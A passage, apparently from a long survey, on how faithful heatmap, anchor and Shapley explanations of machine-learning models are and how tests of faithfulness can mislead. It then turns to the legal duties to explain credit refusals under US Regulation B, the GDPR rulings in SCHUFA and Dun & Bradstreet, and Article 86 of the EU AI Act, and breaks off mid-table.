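Suppose there are eight maps and the label depends on maps 2 and 4 together. Setting maps 5 to 8 to zero leaves the label unchanged, so the search removes them. Removing either half of the remaining four would change the label, so the search tests smaller groups, removes map 1 and then map 3, and stops with maps 2 and 4. DD-CAM then weights each remaining map by how much the class score falls without it, adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the result.

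The final set isn't necessarily the smallest possible, since finding that would take too long. For networks that average their maps and apply one linear layer, DD-CAM uses a shortcut that tests each map only once. Khadka and colleagues say that this gives the same guarantee, but it can fail when some maps count against the label. Suppose the label leads its only rival by 1 point, with contributions of +2, +2 and −3 from three maps. Removing either of the first two would reverse the decision, so the search keeps both. Removing the third raises the lead to 4, so the search removes it. Either of the two remaining maps is now unnecessary, but the search has already tested them and would need a second pass to remove one.

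On 2,000 ImageNet images and eight networks, DD-CAM had the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons with other CAM methods. For convolutional networks with one linear layer, keeping only the highlighted parts of the image lowered the network's confidence by an average of 13.9% with DD-CAM and 15.3% with Grad-CAM. That gain is small, and scores of this kind have their own problems. The gain was far larger for vision transformers, where confidence fell by 8.3% with DD-CAM and 78.5% with Grad-CAM. DD-CAM took about 64 times as long as Grad-CAM on those convolutional networks and about 47 times as long on the transformers.

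On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's heatmaps had a 26.3% overlap with the areas radiologists had marked, compared with 6.0% for Grad-CAM's. But only about 31% of the pixels DD-CAM highlighted were inside those areas. As with other tests of location, a closer match with the radiologists' markings does not establish that the network used the same areas.

In convolutional networks, DD-CAM keeps the original flaw because it still gives each whole feature map one weight. In the example with two locations, DD-CAM keeps the only feature map with a weight of 1, so the heatmap has a value of 2 at location A and 3 at location B. DD-CAM then rescales the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. This leaves A blank, although it determined the score, and gives the strongest colour to B, which the network ignored. The objection is weaker for transformers, where DD-CAM selects patches of the image instead of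 whole maps, although earlier layers have already mixed information between the patches.

A minimal set can also leave out evidence the network used. If several sets would each preserve the label, DD-CAM returns only one, much as Anchors may return either income or the guarantor for an applicant who has both. If a network could reach "pneumonia" from either the lungs or a hospital tag, DD-CAM might keep only the maps that respond to the lungs, and the developer would not find out about the tag.

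## How faithfulness is tested, and how far the tests can be trusted

The evidence that DD-CAM improves on Grad-CAM comes mainly from tests that hide parts of an image and record how the network responds. Developers of heatmap methods usually cite these tests, while critics more often cite tests that scramble the network's weights or plant a feature with a known role. Grad-CAM does well on some of these tests and badly on others.

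### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that do not depend on where a person thinks the heatmap should fall, so a heatmap is not penalised for marking the background when the model relied on it.

The deletion score takes three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap values.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour, a few at a time, and run the network after each step.
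3. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. As thirds of the image disappear in the order set by heatmap A, the probability falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With heatmap B it falls to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The area of each segment is its width, 1/3, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

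heatmap A = 1/3 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15) = 0.40

heatmap B = 1/3 × (0.85 + 0.60 + 0.25) ≈ 0.57

A has the lower score, which is better. Both curves start with the whole picture and end with none of it, so any difference between them comes from the order in which parts of the picture are removed.

The insertion score runs the other way. It starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. These are the results on ImageNet for a ResNet:

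| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding a blank square over the image | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues were proposing, shows the network thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. The test scores explanations by a similar criterion. The comparison also has no random ordering of pixels, so it can't show how far above chance any of the methods scores.

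According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, which would explain why RISE does so well on insertion. Scores also vary with the data, so they mean little outside the comparison they came from. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE has an insertion score of 0.978 on small images of handwritten digits and 0.50 on ImageNet.

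### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that removing pixels can also create false evidence. For example, if the restored region happens to be oval, the network may classify it as a balloon.

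*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour cut a ResNet's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still held most of the information about the label, and most of the original fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

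Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, blanks out the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked most important, and trains networks from scratch on the altered images. If the heatmaps marked the informative pixels, these networks should be less accurate. The team trained five networks for each combination of heatmap method and percentage removed.

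Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels on three datasets, and no better than an edge filter that ignores the network. Two other methods did far better than random. One averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the other measures the variance of the gradients over those copies. The tests did not include Grad-CAM.

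### What ROAR measures

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. When they did not retrain the model, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

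They present this as a success for ROAR, but it also illustrates the main objection to the method: ROAR measures which inputs a new model needs to learn the label, and those may differ from the inputs that the original model used. All 16 features shared a source of noise, and a model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model probably lost accuracy because it relied on those 12.

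Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network is a different model, but argue that if its accuracy drops, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original model too. It is harder to interpret a result where accuracy doesn't drop, because if several parts of the picture carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For this reason, the researchers test several levels of removal.

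Another problem is that the removed area can itself reveal the answer, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a blank patch on the object's side. A retrained network can infer the answer from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the removed areas. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy for one method's heatmaps, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

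### Filling the gaps more naturally

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed area hard to spot by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues tested eight methods based on Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, again without Grad-CAM. They ranked the methods once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. They then compared the two rankings, and also compared rankings with and without retraining:

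| Rankings compared (rank correlation) | Constant colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the method that looked best depended on the order of removal. One version of Integrated Gradients came last of four in one order and first in the other. With ROAD's way of filling the pixels, retraining made so little difference that Rong and colleagues dropped it, which cut computing time by about 99%.

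The agreement between rankings is encouraging, but two tests can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps, probably because a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their surroundings more easily than a whole missing patch.

Some of Grad-CAM's good results on removal tests may come from the smoothness of its maps, which are produced on a coarse grid. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 and found Grad-CAM among the methods that clearly outperformed the rest. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found Grad-CAM slightly ahead of its own method on ROAR, but the gap closed when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

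### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map for the same image. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

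Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first, because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues showed that these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector. The sharp detail that crowdworkers saw in the original Guided Grad-CAM studies is therefore poor evidence of what the network had learned.

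In one example, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the map's values changed immediately, and its rank correlation with the original map, computed with signs included, fell to zero. An analyst looking only at the picture could have mistaken the randomized network for a working one.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how change is measured. On one standard index of structural similarity between images, its maps were among the least changed, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Smooth, coarse maps may simply score as similar on such an index.

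Passing these tests doesn't make a method faithful. In the earlier network with two locations, Grad-CAM gave the higher value to the one that had no effect on the score. New weights would change that map, so Grad-CAM would pass while still marking the wrong place. It also coloured the dead zone in the masked-network experiment. Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as checks for ruling methods out before use.

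*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method fails the weight test depends on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation marked the relevant object and passed the test, since its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The researchers saw no reason, on these results, to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. So a method's failure on ordinary photographs is a good reason not to rely on its maps of such photographs, but it doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights on all images.

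### Tests with a known answer

The multi-object images, the hospital tags and bird photographs with random labels are examples of tests in which researchers arrange the data so that they know what the network must use. These tests avoid the circularity of judging a heatmap by where the object is, and they need no assumption about what an image with missing parts should look like, but the network they examine is unusual by design.

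A method that does well on planted cues may not do well on ordinary classifiers. Guided backpropagation found the right object when that object alone determined the label, but its maps of ordinary photographs barely changed when the model lost its learned weights. A planted cue is usually simple and always present, while an ordinary classifier combines many overlapping cues that vary from picture to picture. SHAP's results on chest X-rays varied even from one planted cue to another.

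A bad result is more informative, because a method that can't find the one feature a network relies on is unlikely to do better when there are dozens. But this holds only for features of a similar kind. If Grad-CAM fails to outline a thin line, for example, it may still be able to locate a large animal.

### A case study with breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the choice of removal procedure matters on one medical network, a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. They ran deletion and insertion in steps of 5%, with a random ordering as a control.

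They removed patches in four ways. Two were black and white masking, which used values far outside the range of the scans. A third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch without changing any pixels.

The methods included Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and two that combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights, which govern how much each patch draws on the others. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

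| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM beat a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random by 0.176, and HiResCAM was also well ahead of it. A researcher who used only black masking would have concluded that none of these heatmaps was very useful.

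In Poolpol and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under all four procedures, and the differences between the two were well within the margins of error. The procedures differed most in whether they could separate the methods from chance. These results support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the protocol.

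The ranking of methods also depended on whether the test used deletion or insertion. Gradient Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM on deletion over the first 30% of the image removed (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better), but Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). HiResCAM did worse than Grad-SAM on full deletion but better on insertion (0.583 against 0.525).

The largest shift came from removing class information. Grad-CAM makes a map for one class, while some attention methods make the same map whichever class the network chose. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 scored by a random order, while the plain attention methods scored about 0.41. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from making maps specific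 to one class.

HiResCAM's poor result does not contradict the proof that it is exact, because that proof covers only convolutional networks with a single layer after the feature maps. The network tested here was a transformer, with further processing between the patches and the answer. Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse, which may have helped it.

The study is limited to one task and one network, which was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should describe a weak network as accurately as a strong one. Attention masking also cannot be used on ordinary convolutional networks, the kind Grad-CAM was designed for.

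### When the networks differ

Removal tests are harder to interpret when they compare one method across several networks. In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) asked whether Grad-CAM is less faithful for a deepfake detector trained by federated learning, where several organisations each train a copy of the network on their own data and share only the updated weights, which a central server averages. Shahid and Mehboob simulated five such organisations and varied how similar their data were.

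It measured faithfulness by replacing the top 10% of pixels with the average colour, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and averaging the fall in the probability of "fake". A higher score is better. In the worked example, heatmap A would score (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.63, and heatmap B about 0.47.

| Training | Accuracy | Average fall in "fake" | Overlap with the central network's heatmaps |
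|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.31% | 0.069 | – |
| Federated, similar data | 96.68% | 0.166 | 0.513 |
| Federated, moderately different data | 95.31% | 0.108 | 0.547 |
| Federated, more different data | 94.43% | 0.049 | 0.534 |
| Federated, extremely different data | 78.42% | −0.010 | 0.132 |

Shahid and Mehboob conclude that federated training preserves or improves faithfulness unless the organisations' data are extremely different, in which case the heatmaps become actively misleading. In their own results, however, faithfulness is already slightly lower than the central network's in the third federated setting.

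These numbers may also not measure the heatmaps at all. The study reports no control with a random masking order, so one network could score higher than another with any heatmap because it reacts more to grey patches. The average also includes real faces, for which a good detector's "fake" probability starts near zero. Masking can hardly lower that probability and may raise it, which counts against the heatmap.

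The negative score in the last row is especially weak evidence of misleading maps. Scores in that row varied much less between images than those in the other rows (a standard deviation of 0.06, against about 0.3), which suggests that the network's confidence barely changed whatever the mask covered. If five sixths of the test images are fake, as in the dataset's clips, a detector that labelled every image fake would be right 83% of the time, more often than this one.

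The overlap figures, which compare the top 20% of each heatmap, are easier to interpret because two unrelated maps would overlap by about 0.11. An overlap of 0.132 is therefore close to chance, which confirms that the last network's heatmaps had little in common with the central network's. But a different network may base its decisions on different features, so this isn't a test of faithfulness either.

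### Recent benchmarks

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes deletion and insertion as still the standard benchmarks. Researchers now also use them to check individual applications. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) applied both, along with weight randomization, to Grad-CAM maps of hand signs, and concluded that the tests confirm that predictions follow the signing hand. These tests are much better than showing a few attractive maps, but "confirm" is too strong, because the scores depend heavily on the method of removal and passing the weight test establishes little.

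*Learn to Rank* (2026) reduces the dependence on one fill by averaging over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. In one ImageNet comparison, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.286 and an insertion score of 0.498 for a vision transformer. But the average can hide disagreement between fills, which the breast study suggests may be large. The paper's own method learns its rankings by optimising scores of this type, so the researchers also report ROAD and other measures to show that its lead isn't just a result of that training.

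Khadka and colleagues face a similar difficulty, since DD-CAM selects feature maps by a criterion close to what their tests measure. They compared DD-CAM only with other CAM methods because they consider their measures not directly compatible with LIME and SHAP. For segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) notes that two adaptations in the Grad-CAM family had been validated only by visual comparison, and introduces deletion tests for them.

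### An equivalent test for anchors

Sarpong and Commey describe two common measures for methods that select features. "Comprehensiveness" is the fall in the prediction when the selected features are removed, and "sufficiency" is the fall when only those features are kept. An anchor is meant only to be sufficient. The applicant with both sufficient income and a guarantor would still be approved without the income, so a test of comprehensiveness would wrongly count the anchor "sufficient income" as a failure.

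The fair test is to hold the anchor's features fixed and change everything else. Anchors already measures precision this way, so repeating the test with the same perturbation distribution would mostly reveal sampling error. The test becomes useful when the tester changes the inputs differently. The precision of the rule "northern postcode" fell sharply when overwritten rows replaced real ones, and the precision of the rule "good" would fall if every "very" were removed at once. In both cases, the drop in precision shows that the rule predicts well under one procedure but misdescribes what the model relies on.

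To check whether the model uses a feature in the rule, an examiner can change only that feature across many inputs. If the prediction never changes, the feature probably doesn't belong in the explanation. Formal checks go further by using a solver to search for any exception.

Such a test also needs a random rule with the same number of conditions as the anchor, a control that the deepfake study lacked. This would show how much of the anchor's precision comes from the model giving most inputs the same answer. Comparisons with LIME would also have to keep equal amounts of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that tests on text may unfairly penalise methods that remove different amounts of information, and a two-word anchor keeps far less of a review than a list of ten weighted words.

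## What the law requires when a decision must be explained

An applicant who is refused a loan can't run the lender's model to test an explanation, so they depend on what the law requires the lender to disclose. US law requires the lender to name its main reasons, while European Union law requires an account of how the applicant's data led to the result. Neither prescribes a method such as SHAP or Anchors, so the lender has to find one that provides the information the law requires.

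### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required creditors to give specific reasons for "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account and making its terms worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B. A creditor has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. It can give its reasons then or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't give failure to reach a qualifying score as the only reason.

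The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its relevance will puzzle the applicant, as "age of automobile" might. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

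The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the lender example, approval requires sufficient income or a guarantor, and the lender could send the applicant who has neither a notice listing "income; guarantor". The notice would be accurate, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether one of the two would have been enough.

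A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a lender uses a credit score. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, listed in order of their effect, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the score and not the lender's decision, which may also depend on income or a guarantor. The commentary states that disclosing them doesn't satisfy ECOA. A lender that combines a purchased score with its own model must therefore explain both calculations.

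### From scorecards to Shapley values

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons when a credit scoring system refuses someone. Both assume that each factor earns points. The creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and the applicant scores 45:

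| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | −25 | 32 | −12 |
| Income | 15 | 35 | −20 | 33 | −18 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | −10 | 18 | −8 |
| Total | 45 | 100 | −55 | 83 | −38 |

Payment history comes first in one comparison and income in the other. Regulation B accepts both.

These gaps are also Shapley values. When a score is a plain sum, revealing one factor moves the expected total by the same amount whatever else is already known, so the order of revealing makes no difference:

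Shapley value of a factor = applicant's points − average points in the reference group

That holds for the usual version of SHAP, which treats the factors as independent. The two methods in the commentary differ only in their reference group. A lender with an additive scorecard can therefore use SHAP with either reference group and get the same answer as a method already approved in the commentary.

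The first two methods do not fit boosted trees or neural networks, which do not assign points to each factor. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two. SHAP is a natural candidate, but it is hard to say what its results should resemble when the first two methods produce none. The law firm Skadden (2024) points out that this part of the commentary had not changed materially in more than 20 years and did not account for AI models.

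### The CFPB circulars

The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that creditors may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence.

In the circular's first endnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some creditors might use post-hoc explanations. It called these explanations approximations and wrote that creditors must still be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The CFPB did not ban post-hoc explanations, but it made creditors responsible for showing that they were accurate.

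Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a creditor may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms when none of them is the specific, accurate reason for its decision. For example, if a creditor using a model refused someone because of how often they had changed address, it could not tick "length of residence" as the nearest match.

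Neither circular is in force. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said that it now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, that it is cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody has a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", as the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) also notes.

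In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB made no specific objection to either circular on refusal notices. The National Consumer Law Center says in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents. This is slightly overstated, because a footnote criticises one of them, an advisory opinion about fees for account information.

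The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Much of the circulars' text quoted the regulation and its commentary, including the rule against ticking the closest reason on a form. Lenders no longer have the explicit statement that they may not use a model they cannot explain, or the endnote about validating post-hoc methods.

Nothing appears to have replaced the circulars. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page lists two changes to Regulation B in 2026, and neither changes the notice duty. The first, of 22 April, removed liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that seem neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not include the notice requirements among the core changes it describes. The second, of 1 May, dropped the reasons for denial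 from the data that lenders report about small-business loans. This will make it harder for outsiders to study whether the stated reasons form a plausible pattern.

In one trade-press column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the CFPB issued a successor, "Circular 2026-03", on 5 May 2026 with much the same message as the 2022 circular. No such circular appears in the agency's list of regulatory actions or in its activity log, *Recent updates*, although the log is incomplete. The number may be a slip for 2022-03, and lenders should not rely on the reported circular without finding the document.

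Enforcement has changed more than the law. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons is still breaking the law, but the CFPB is less likely to act against it. The CFPB has announced that it will not prioritise action against firms for departing from the withdrawn guidance and will limit its enforcement to what statute requires. Other federal regulators and the states can still act, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves.

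### The refused applicant's notice

For the applicant with neither sufficient income nor a guarantor, an anchor and a Shapley ranking would both produce a valid notice under Regulation B, provided that half of applicants have each feature. The anchor contains both conditions, and the Shapley values are −3/8 each, so either notice would list both factors. A single counterfactual such as "you would have received the loan with a higher income" would be true but would omit the guarantor, which was just as important.

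The case is less clear when only one applicant in fifty has a guarantor. The model then approves 51% of applicants, and the Shapley values are:

income = 1/2 × (0.02 − 0.51) + 1/2 × (0 − 0.50) = −0.495

guarantor = 1/2 × (0.50 − 0.51) + 1/2 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.015

An anchor would also leave out the missing guarantor, although finding a guarantor would still have reversed the decision. Whether the missing guarantor was a "principal reason" depends on what that phrase means. The commentary's methods compare the applicant with other applicants, nearly all of whom also lack a guarantor, so by that standard it was a minor factor. On this point the anchor and the Shapley ranking follow the regulation closely, but neither they nor the regulation serves the applicant well.

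According to the CFPB, the notice requirement is meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their standing by telling them the reasons. A ranking against the average can help discourage discrimination without telling applicants what to correct or improve.

A notice based on an anchor that names an unused feature would be false and would breach the regulation more plainly, because the reasons may include only factors that the system actually scored. SHAP can also give weight to an unused feature if the lender chooses a version that accounts for correlations. In the postcode example, the model used only income. Half of all applicants earned enough, but none of the southerners did. For a refused southerner, knowing either the postcode or the income lowers the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0, and adding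 the other changes nothing, so SHAP splits the drop equally and gives each −0.25. The notice would then list the postcode, which the model never used, and might suggest discrimination that had not taken place. The usual version of SHAP gives −0.5 to income and 0 to the postcode.

### Decisions made in stages

Lenders often apply fixed rules before they run a model. If a lender automatically refuses an applicant under one of these rules, for instance because of a bankruptcy, the commentary requires the lender to disclose that specific factor.

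Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, then refuses anyone left who has insufficient income. One applicant in twenty has a bankruptcy and half have insufficient income, independently of each other. For an applicant with both, an anchor calculated on the whole system could name either factor, since each rule has a precision of 1:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1 | 0.05 |
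| Insufficient income | 1 | 0.50 |

Anchors selects the rule with greater coverage, so it would return insufficient income. That rule is true of the system, but it is the wrong reason to put in the letter because the lender refused this applicant at the first step and never considered income. SHAP would also be wrong, because it would attribute the refusal equally to the two factors. The lender can find the correct reason without an explanation method by checking its log of which step refused the application.

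The same principle covers decisions that combine a score with a person's judgment. If the score refused the applicant, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed and a loan officer then refused, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer decided, the reasons must come from both, and an explanation of the model can't supply the officer's part.

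### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit, but its duties to explain apply only to certain automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

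Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation uses automated decision-making of this kind, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The word "explanation" appears in one of the regulation's recitals, which help interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves.

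The Court of Justice of the European Union settled two points, the first in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). The case concerned a German credit agency that sold scores to banks. A woman who could not get a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It also argued that the bank made the decisions, not the agency.

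The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have a duty to give the applicant information that only the agency has. The effect is similar to the American separation of credit scores from lending decisions, except that in Europe the agency may have to give the applicant an explanation directly.

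### What a useful explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, decided in February 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know why, and Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy.

The Court held that Article 15 gives the customer a right to an explanation of the individual result. The company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The customer must be able to understand which data the company used and how, because otherwise they couldn't contest the decision effectively.

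The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail would not be enough, because neither is concise or intelligible to most people. The complexity of a system does not justify a lesser explanation.

This suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation fairly closely. For the refused loan applicant, "either a sufficient income or a guarantor would have changed the result" states the lender's whole rule. A model with many inputs is harder to explain this way, because Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals for each applicant, and any one of them would reveal very little about the principles the lender applied.

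A Shapley ranking is a poorer fit because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, it does not reliably show what a small change would do. An anchor such as "Applicants with insufficient income and no guarantor are refused" gives conditions under which the result stays the same, but an applicant contesting the decision needs to know when it would change.

A company cannot refuse a request for an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The Court ruled that national law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule. An independent body may therefore get to examine the model, though the judgment doesn't specify which explanation method that body should accept.

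### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

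Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply to decisions that are only partly automated. It could cover a loan officer's decision that relied partly on a model's recommendation. The organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, must explain the decision, even if another company built the model.

None of the three explanation methods can meet this duty alone, because none describes the system's role. An applicant needs to know whether the model refused the loan by itself, recommended refusal or supplied a score that was one of several considerations. An accurate list of features would help identify the "main elements" of the decision, but a human reviewer may have added others.

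The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will often apply instead to fully automated refusals. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, will give borrowers a right to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing. Article 86 may therefore add little for consumer loans.

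It is unclear whether Article 86 can be used before December 2027. The Act's original timetable made it applicable from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus amendments, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in the part of the Act on enforcement and remedies, not the chapter that contains those duties, which suggests that the delay doesn't cover it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed chapter. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until those rules apply. An applicant refused in late 2026 would have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

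### The three explanations side by side

This is what each method would give the applicant who has neither sufficient income nor a guarantor, when half of applicants have each:

| Explanation | Regulation B | GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor: "With insufficient income and no guarantor, the model refuses" | Met, because both reasons appear | Partly met. It gives the rule for refusal but not what would change the result | Partly met. It gives the main elements but not the system's role |
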